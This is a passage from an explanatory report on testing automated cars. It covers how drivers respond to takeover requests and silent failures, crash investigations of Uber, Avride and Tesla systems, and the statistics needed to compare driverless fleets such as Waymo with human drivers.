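No hazard followed the requests in Gothenburg, so drivers had little reason to hurry. Pipkorn and colleagues added one on the test track. Participants followed another car at 70 km/h until it changed lane and revealed a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead, which the automation would not avoid. Seventeen drivers had received the takeover request 175 metres from the balloon car, nine seconds before they would have reached it, and 16 had received it at 350 metres, 18 seconds before. A third group of 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed but leaves the steering to the driver.

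Nobody hit the obstacle. Drivers who got the late request swerved hardest, with an average peak sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s², compared with 2.1 m/s² for drivers with cruise control and 1.5 m/s² for those who got the early request. An early request seems to make the manoeuvre gentler, even though it didn't make people deactivate the automation any sooner.

The late group took 5.7 seconds on average to begin watching the road without interruption, and the early group took 9.3 seconds. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because the late group had only about nine seconds before reaching the obstacle. Even so, 5.7 seconds is much less than the Gothenburg figure of 15, so that figure probably isn't a fixed human limit. It may better describe what people do when nothing seems urgent, although a car ahead can still brake during those 15 seconds.

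In a separate experiment on the duration of automated driving, Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 Volvo employees play a game on a tablet for either 4.5 or 14 minutes before they took over and steered through a set of traffic cones. The average takeover time was 2.91 seconds after the short period and 3.53 seconds after the long one. Four drivers, all after the long period, failed to hold the buttons down long enough at their first attempt. Excluding them lowers the long-period average to 3.12 seconds and removes about two thirds of the difference, so fatigue may not be the main cause.

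All the drivers got through the cones without hitting any, and they began steering slightly earlier than in manual driving. However, they had practised the course beforehand. Fourteen minutes is also short for a motorway journey, and simulator studies that compared 10 minutes with an hour, or 25 minutes with 50, found that people drove worse after the longer period.

### Differences between simulators and roads

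In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers had five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle after a request. Some left their lane, and accelerations were two to three times as high as in manual driving. The test-track drivers did much better, but they had the advantage of time to prepare as well as a real car. In most simulator studies, the obstacle appears at the same moment as the request, so drivers have to put down the phone and find the wheel while the obstacle gets closer. On the track, drivers had about six seconds to do this before the car ahead revealed the obstacle or cones, or about 15 seconds if they had received the early request.

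Pipkorn acknowledges that her experiments can't separate the effect of the timing from that of the test environment. To do so, researchers would have to run the same scenario, with the same timing, in both environments.

Other comparisons suggest that simulators don't err consistently in one direction. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a partly staged road study by Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in which drivers responded faster than in a simulator. But the Gothenburg drivers watched the road less during automation (41 per cent of the time) than drivers in an earlier simulator study (54 per cent). People may look away more on a real road because they trust the car, or because the journey is duller. The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

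Simulators are generally better at showing which of two designs works better than at measuring exactly how many seconds drivers need. In a simulator study, *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked 41 people to watch the road when they were 12 seconds from a zebra crossing. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed seven seconds later. Participants responded faster to this request than to a takeover request given alone five seconds before a collision. This is a good reason to try an early "please monitor" message on the road, but a developer would need a road trial to find out how much time it saves. The benefit also depends on the takeover request, because participants responded later, and sometimes not at all, when none followed the message.

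### Driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams

The 2026 study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues took place on Dutch roads in November 2024. Its participants were eight senior assessors from the national driving test organisation, who train new examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace, facing a screen that showed the road ahead, with a steering wheel and pedals that did not control the car. A professional drove from the front. The researchers wanted to know what a competent user should do, so they asked the assessors to think aloud.

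The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests. Four of the urgent requests had escalated from non-urgent ones. The assessors also took over 43 times without a request, about once for every two requests. Several assessors did this because the car left large gaps or held up other traffic. Logging only the system's requests would miss these takeovers, which may be the ones other road users notice most.

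The assessors usually checked their mirrors at once, and they wanted to know the reason for the request. One received a request in a steady queue and could see no reason to take over. If the display had shown "tunnel ahead" or "motorcycle on the left", he would have known where to look first. The assessors also kept watching the road during automation, which differs sharply from the behaviour in Gothenburg. One assessor attributed this habit to his profession.

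These results describe the habits of experts, not ordinary buyers. The participants knew that the automation was simulated, and thinking aloud may have kept them alert. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that the experimenters differed in when they issued requests. They used a large language model to sort the comments into themes, and other models produced similar ones. Agreement between models is weaker support than agreement with a human analyst, since the models may miss the same themes. The study gives no takeover times, and because the controls were dummies, it can't show how well anyone drove afterwards.

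The researchers also cite a 2025 road study by Kim and colleagues, in which drivers became confused about which mode the car was in after a transition from Level 3. A driver who wrongly believes that the automation is still on may record a good takeover time and then look away again a few seconds later.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems, the main type of Level 3 system. It restricts them to roads with controlled access and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but an amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lane during a minimal risk manoeuvre. More than 50 contracting parties apply the regulation, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues.

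The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The system must keep driving after it issues one and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless the system or vehicle has a severe failure. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help.

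The allowance fits the evidence fairly well for such planned events. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 metres before the event. A driver who takes over and stays at 130 km/h will reach the event 14.5 seconds after the request, which is about how long attention took to return to normal in Gothenburg. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives 201 metres and 12 seconds. All the Gothenburg drivers had deactivated the automation within ten seconds, but nobody has shown that a more varied group on a faster road would do the same.

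Unplanned events are more difficult because the driver may not have time to take over. If the software first detects a stopped vehicle at 185 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in about five seconds, half of a ten-second takeover period. Testers therefore need to check that the system brakes or swerves by itself, without waiting for the driver.

The driver also doesn't have to spend any minimum part of the ten seconds looking around. Someone who deactivates the automation after four seconds at 80 km/h, but whose attention returns to normal only after 15 seconds, drives 244 metres in between. A longer allowance wouldn't help this driver. Pipkorn suggests using a driver-monitoring camera to prevent deactivation until the driver has looked at the road. Such a lock would need testing too, because a camera that fails to recognise a glance could stop an alert driver from taking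 over.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Bazilinskyy and colleagues name two commercially available Level 3 systems, Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot and BMW Personal Pilot. They also report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 offerings because of low demand, expensive hardware and narrow ODDs. A system that has launched may therefore no longer be available in new cars. Some of these manufacturers plan to return to Level 3 later or go straight to Level 4.

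Much less is known about takeovers in these cars than about staged takeovers. The researchers believe frequent requests contributed to the commercial setbacks, but they don't report how many requests per hour either product issued. They recommend studying the commercial systems over longer periods.

A manufacturer could fill much of this gap with data from its own vehicles. For every request, it would need to log the cause, the speed, the takeover time and whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre. It would also need to record the total hours of automated driving to calculate how often drivers are interrupted. If drivers consent, a short clip from the cabin camera would show where they were looking.

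### A protocol for testing takeovers

A trial might test the claim that at least 99 per cent of drivers look at the road and then deactivate the automation within ten seconds of the takeover request.

**Participants.** The sample should resemble the people who will use the car, including some who have never used driver assistance. Employees and professional drivers are suitable for a pilot study but not for the main result. Thirty participants are too few to show much about slow responders. If one driver in 20 needs more than ten seconds to take over, a random sample of 30 has a 21 per cent chance of including none. Testers need about 300 drivers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the slowest 1 per cent. With four sessions a day, that would occupy one car for 75 working days. Giving 30 drivers ten requests each is cheaper, but it mostly shows how the responses of the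 same 30 people vary.

**Distraction.** Testers should assign some of the drivers' activities, because cautious participants may just watch the road if left to choose. A reasonable set would include no task, a video on a fixed screen, typing on a phone, and a task that occupies both hands. Testers should also record where each driver is looking when the request comes. In Gothenburg, gaze direction was more closely related to the response than the number of earlier requests. Testers should report results for drivers who were already watching the road in a separate row, since these can make the average look reassuring.

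Testers should analyze each participant's first takeover request separately from later ones, because a new owner will experience a first request only once. Participants should then return on several days over a few weeks for drives with automated periods of different lengths and requests at unpredictable times. In a simulator study by Metz and colleagues, drivers trusted the system more and watched the road less over six sessions. Practice may make drivers quicker with the controls but less attentive to the road, so testers need to measure both.

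As a baseline, each driver should also drive the same roads manually, with the same people in the car. Testers can't stage a dangerous obstacle in public traffic, so they should use a test track for that. Each participant should meet the surprise obstacle only once. On a closed course, testers can also use real automation instead of a hidden driver, as Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021) did in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*.

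The report should give the full range of response times and describe every slow case, because an average can hide them. If 95 drivers take three seconds and five take 15, the average is only 3.6 seconds. On the Swedish test track, one of the slowest drivers was using a phone and a notebook, with both feet up on the seat. Two others pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them. These cases should stay in the results, because customers will make the same mistakes. A better switch might help the two drivers who had trouble with the buttons, but it would do little for the distracted one.

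A driver who never responds to a takeover request has no takeover time, so an average of takeover times leaves out the worst result. Testers should count everyone who has not taken over by the deadline as a failure, and record failed button presses separately from requests the driver didn't notice. They should also check whether missing video hides slow responses, since a camera is most likely to fail to capture the driver's eyes when the driver is bent over a phone.

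If the driver doesn't take over, safety depends on the minimal risk manoeuvre. A staged car can't test this manoeuvre because a human performs the stop. Developers have to test it with the real system, first on a closed track, with a driver who deliberately ignores the request.

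## Testing whether a supervising driver catches a failure without warning

If perception software misses a stopped van, the system may issue no takeover request, because its object list shows a clear road. The remaining safeguard is the person supervising the car, who must notice the van, realise that the car isn't going to brake, and act in time. Safety drivers in trials and owners of Level 2 cars both have this job.

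*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of failure without warning. A system limitation is a weakness that the manufacturer declares, often in the manual, such as being unable to detect some objects in the lane. In a silent failure, the system does not work as intended. The driver could have learned about a declared limitation beforehand.

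### How much time the driver has

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h towards a stationary van that comes into view 150 metres ahead.

| Distance to the van | Time to impact at 70 km/h | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 7.7 s | The driver can first see the van |
| 76 m | 3.9 s | A working system would begin braking gently, at 2.5 m/s² |
| 32 m | 1.6 s | Last point at which hard braking, at 6 m/s², avoids a collision |

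For the first 74 metres, a car that has missed the van behaves exactly like one that has detected it. The driver first sees evidence of a failure when the car doesn't slow down at 76 metres, and then has 2.3 seconds until the last point for hard braking. If reacting and moving a foot to the brake takes 1.5 seconds, the driver has 0.8 seconds to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself.

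This margin depends on how early the system normally brakes. If it usually brakes later, at 4 m/s², a working car would start to slow only 47 metres from the van, and the driver would have only 0.8 seconds in total. A system that brakes early is easier to supervise than one that brakes late, even if both detect vans equally well. This is another reason to let safety drivers brake early, for example at 100 metres, and to accept some unnecessary takeovers.

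### Drivers who hit an obstacle they were watching

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers spent 30 minutes supervising staged automation in a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and warned them that the system might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of them had received classroom training on this.

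The car ahead then changed lane and revealed an obstacle three seconds away, as in the test-track study of takeover requests. Here the obstacle was a balloon car or a garbage bag. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object.

Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to time each driver's response. Drivers could glimpse the object from the top of a rise 206 metres away, before the car ahead hid it again. In the larger experiment, with 60 drivers, half had shown visible surprise by about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the median driver did not start steering until about 1.5 seconds before. Most drivers therefore seem to have noticed something unusual early but waited to steer.

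In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and a third never touched the wheel.

The researchers had required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, with reminders if they let go.

| Requirement | Hit the balloon car | Hit the garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
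| None | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

These results show that holding the wheel doesn't reliably prevent a crash, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Also, 16 of the drivers in the second row had received only written instructions. Pipkorn and colleagues add that holding the wheel may help in other situations, such as when the car abruptly steers the wrong way and the driver counter-steers by reflex.

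The drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more. In interviews after the drive, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation to handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association rather than proof of cause.

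One proposed explanation is that drivers act when an object ahead grows in their view faster than they predicted. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting. The theory fits the late steering, but it doesn't fully explain why 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

The 28 per cent figure should not be applied to public roads. Participants knew they were in a study, with researchers on board and no other traffic, and may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. But they had only half an hour to build trust, while an owner may have had months. The comparison with Level 3 is more informative, because nobody crashed in Pipkorn's experiment when a takeover request came first.

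### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the road was dry, the street lights were on, and the automated driving system was controlling the car with an operator in the driver's seat.

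The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

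At 70 km/h, a car covers 109 metres in 5.6 seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. It needs 41 metres to stop, including a half-second delay. A tester who checked only whether the object list contained an entry for the woman would have recorded a successful detection.

Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Better gaze monitoring might have helped in Tempe, but the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track were already looking at the obstacle.

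### Avride's sixteen crashes

Avride, a robotaxi start-up, has offered rides in Dallas through Uber since December 2025. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 16 crashes involving its cars in Dallas and Austin, described in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

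Lane changes can leave an operator even less time than a stopped van. If two cars 1.9 metres wide drive side by side in the middle of lanes 3.6 metres wide, the gap between them is 1.7 metres. A car moving sideways at one metre per second closes that gap in 1.7 seconds, and at first the movement looks like an ordinary lane change. In one of the crashes reported to NHTSA, an Avride car travelling at 7 mph (11 km/h) hit a heavy truck while changing lanes. A car can stop within about 2.5 metres at that speed, so the operator's main difficulty was probably recognising the error in time.

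Avride gave a similar explanation when it recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it said that sideways manoeuvres could happen with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. This explanation is plausible, but neither document contains data on where the operators were looking.

The crash count also doesn't show how reliably the operators caught errors. They may have missed 16 dangerous errors out of 20, or 16 out of 2,000. To find out, investigators would need the number of errors operators caught. Avride reviewed the crashes alongside its disengagement and near-miss records, but its recall report gives no totals for either. The sources also count the incidents differently. NHTSA's list has 18 entries for 16 crashes because one report appears in three versions, while Avride refers to 21 incidents in the same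 investigation.

Part of Avride's remedy is a collision warning for the operator. This helps only if the warning system detects conflicts that the driving software misses. If both use the same object list and the neighbouring car is missing from it, the operator will get no warning.

### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so its drivers have to catch its errors. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust to an engineering analysis, a step that often precedes a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that poor visibility was impairing its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla found in its own analysis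 that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks for much of the information needed to calculate a driver's time budget, including how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. The request covers any crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds beforehand. Without such a window, a system failure would count as a crash under manual control if the driver grabbed the wheel one second before impact.

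NHTSA also requested mileage for each driving mode, which it needs to calculate crash rates from the nine crashes. The agency believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of limitations in Tesla's data. Glare that hides a car from the cameras may also hide it from the supervising driver, so a driver who catches most errors on a clear day may catch far fewer when visibility is poor.

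In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, covering about 2.88 million Teslas, into traffic violations committed with FSD engaged (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2025). The reports included cases of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic.

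In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly US crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic assistance system, was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the crashes.

### Separating the driver from the system

A trial with a safety driver measures the system and the driver together. Suppose system A makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres and its drivers miss 1 per cent of them. System B makes 10, but its drivers have learned to trust it and miss 10 per cent. If every missed error causes a crash, both systems have one crash per million kilometres, although A would be ten times as dangerous as B without a driver.

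In a 200,000 km trial, system A would make about 20 dangerous errors. If drivers catch each one independently with 99 per cent probability, they have an 82 per cent chance of catching all 20. If they do, the trial would end without a crash and could look like good evidence for removing the driver.

A poor supervising driver can also cause crashes that the system would have avoided, for example by swerving into the next lane while the car is already braking. Investigators should record these crashes separately from system errors the driver failed to catch.

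To measure how reliably a supervising driver catches failures, testers should first find the dangerous errors in the logs, without using the driver's reaction to decide which errors count as dangerous. Suppose they find 40, and the driver acted in time in 34 cases, too late in four and not at all in two. The catch rate is 85 per cent. If the six missed errors happened to cause no collision, the crash record would still be clean. For each error, testers should also record how much time was left when the driver acted. A takeover with two seconds to spare and one with a tenth of a second both prevent a crash, but if many takeovers in a trial are as late as the second, its drivers have avoided crashes by luck.

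Drivers' own reports help find errors but are less useful for counting them. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one FSD user recalled taking over for an object that the car's display did not show. He had noticed it only because his fiancée pointed it out. For a time, Tesla made drivers choose a reason after each takeover, but many were so annoyed that they always pressed "Critical", according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026).

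Testers can measure the driver separately by staging errors on a closed track. They might delete a real obstacle from the object list while a second person stands ready to brake. As with surprise obstacles in takeover tests, each driver should face only one staged error. Testers should also calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error, since drivers may handle a slow drift well and a sudden lane change badly.

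On public roads, testers can randomly assign drivers to identical cars. If routes and conditions are also comparable, consistent differences in takeovers between drivers reflect the drivers rather than the software. Comparing two software versions with the same drivers is harder, because people may trust the newer version more and watch it less closely.

### Would attention monitoring solve the problem?

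An attention monitor uses a camera to check where the driver is looking and warns them if they look away for too long. The Tempe crash is a strong reason to use one. A camera recorded the operator looking down, but a recording can prevent a crash only if software or a supervisor acts on it at the time.

The track experiments also provide some support. Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Slow responses to reminders were another sign of risk. A monitor could use these patterns to identify drivers who need a break or shouldn't supervise a test car.

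But all 21 crashes in those experiments happened despite the reminders. Tivesten and colleagues also found a higher risk among drivers whose gaze stayed unusually fixed on the road ahead, even though these drivers would get excellent marks on a simple eyes-on-road score. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a van, but not whether the driver expects the car to brake for it.

Monitoring settings can also distort the results of a trial. The November 2026 release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), claim a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. They also describe attention monitoring that works better when drivers wear hats or sunglasses but is less strict in higher-speed driving profiles. If drivers watch the road less, they may intervene less often even if the software makes as many errors as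 before. Comparisons of intervention rates across versions therefore need the same monitoring settings.

Attention monitoring is worth having in a supervised trial because it addresses a known cause of crashes, but testers should judge it by how drivers respond to staged errors rather than by how long they look at the road. They could randomly assign drivers to cars with and without the monitor and give each driver one surprise obstacle. They would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28 to 14 per cent.

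## Calculating how much driving supports a safety claim

Even a dangerous car with no safety driver on board can finish a short trial without a crash. To calculate how long a trial must be, testers usually start with the Poisson model, which gives the probability of each possible number of rare events over a given distance.

### How far a car must drive without a failure

If a car has λ crashes per kilometre on average, the probability of exactly *k* crashes in *n* kilometres is

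*P*(*k*) = (λ*n*)ᵏ × e^(−λ*n*) / *k*!

The model assumes that the rate stays constant and that crashes happen one at a time and independently of each other. Road trials can violate these assumptions. A software update can change the rate suddenly, and low sun at one crossing can cause several failures in an afternoon.

With *k* = 0, the formula reduces to e^(−λ*n*), which is the chance that a car with a true rate of λ completes the trial without a crash. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below λ, testers have to drive until that chance falls to 1 − *C*:

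*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so after *n* kilometres without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per kilometre. This is known as the rule of three. The confidence level describes the test rather than the car. If many cars had a failure rate exactly at the limit, about one in 20 would still drive *n* kilometres without a failure.

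The rule also applies to encounters. A claim that a system detects stationary vehicles in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the claim covers wet roads separately, it needs another 3,000 on wet roads. The pedestrian detector, with a target of one failure in 200,000 encounters, needs 600,000 encounters without a failure, or 30 million km at one encounter every 50 km.

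A single failure raises the required distance from 3.00/λ to 4.74/λ, and a second raises it to 6.30/λ. Testers should fix the distance beforehand, because extending the trial after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives a bad car more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles (442 million km) without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 given in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the distance falls to 224 million miles.

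Driving that distance would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate is 20 per cent lower, a trial needs more than 10 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing any improvement at the same confidence level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

### Why repeated laps make an interval too narrow

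The Poisson model also gives a confidence interval for a trial with failures. In the Munich field test, Seegert and colleagues recorded 30 disengagements in 236 km, or 0.127 per km. The chance of 30 or more disengagements would be 2.5 per cent if the expected number were 20.2, and the chance of 30 or fewer would be 2.5 per cent if it were 42.8. Dividing these limits by 236 km gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.086 to 0.181 per km.

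This interval is reasonable for further laps of the same route in the same week, but too narrow for suburban driving in general, because repeated laps provide little evidence about other roads. The counts per ride don't reveal this problem because they roughly match the model. At an average of 1.15 disengagements per ride, the model predicts about eight rides without any, and there were six.

Suppose about two thirds of comparable routes have a disengagement rate within a factor of 1.65 of the typical rate. Allowing for this variation widens the interval to roughly 0.045 to 0.36 disengagements per km. Unlimited laps of the Munich route would narrow it only to about 0.048 to 0.34. If the team had driven the same 236 km across ten routes with the same number of disengagements, the interval would be about 0.08 to 0.20.

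### What the largest driverless fleet shows

Waymo has driven enough miles without human drivers for its safety to be compared directly with people's. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for its competitors because US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by US motor insurers.

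The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that its cars had 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over that distance. On its public data page, Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Peer reviewers have examined the method, but not necessarily each update.

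In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

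| Source and distance | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
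| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's figures are calculated from its crash counts using the Poisson model, with the human rates treated as exact. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. All four rows exclude motorways.

Small samples explain some odd results for individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but the Waymo rate was based on only two crashes. The interval for that rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the cars could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

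#### The choice of benchmark

In San Francisco, the result depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. US estimates suggest that about 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Much of the rest probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, while the IIHS figure of 1.27 covers the whole urban area.

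Waymo's cars do better under either benchmark. They had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by Waymo's method and 76 per cent fewer by IIHS's. But Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent for all police-reportable crashes in the city. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. Without Waymo's correction for unreported injuries, its overall figure would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent, so the correction explains little of the advantage.

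A more basic criticism is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a service "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for judging the effect on today's roads, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. It also cites an insurance study of about 25 million miles that used a stricter benchmark, recent-model cars driven by people. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims, although that benchmark can still include drunk drivers.

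#### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in crashes reported by all US operators. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 28 per cent caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent and narrows the gap by about 42 per cent.

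Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which weakens any claim that the driving software alone explains the fall in injuries. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't account for most of the improvement.

Waymo's cars also don't seem to have increased rear-end crashes, though critics might suspect that cautious cars brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven ones, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's later data, front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48 per cent, a much smaller reduction than the 96 per cent for injury crashes at intersections.

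Jang's comparison also includes companies that publish no mileage. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers was one. Without the dominant operator, the driverless ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. These ratios describe the mix of crashes, so a company could have a low ratio and still crash often.

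### Why the record doesn't yet settle the death rate

Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that doesn't establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if there were no deaths, and it is based on a national rate that includes motorways. That rate is also based on the number of deaths, while the fleet comparisons use the number of vehicles involved in crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles involved.

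Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark of 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million human-driven miles, based on 4,895 involvements over 222 billion miles. Waymo had none in its first 50 million driverless miles. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 over that distance and have a one in three chance of none.

Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. With no more than one, Waymo could claim a lower rate at 95 per cent confidence, but two would fall just short. Even if its true rate were 80 per cent below the human one, it would have a one in three chance of two or more. The company doesn't give a separate count of fatal crashes and says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result. Its data support a claim about serious injuries and deaths combined, but not yet one about deaths alone.

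### Ways to need fewer miles

#### Less severe crashes

Minor crashes happen more often than deaths, so testers can measure their rate over a shorter distance. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark. These drivers caused roughly one crash per 30,829 miles, so a driverless car would need to cover about 92,000 miles without causing one to support a safety claim. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the required distance was about 510,000 miles.

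The researchers then read reports of 21 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over 1.24 million miles. They judged the car at fault in five and saw a meaningful risk of injury in at most two. With two such crashes, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the cars drive at least 197,000 miles per crash, compared with 170,000 for the human drivers. A third such crash would have lowered the cars' figure to 160,000. The favourable result therefore depended on how the researchers classified a single crash from a written report. They acknowledge that the reports often lacked basic details such as speed.

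Using minor crashes to predict severe ones assumes that the ratio between the two is similar for human and automated driving. The ratios appear to differ in Waymo's data, where the human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each serious or fatal one, while Waymo's own cars have had about 60. The assumption would therefore have understated the safety benefit of Waymo's cars. It would also understate the risk of severe crashes for a car that rarely had minor crashes but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian.

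#### Near misses
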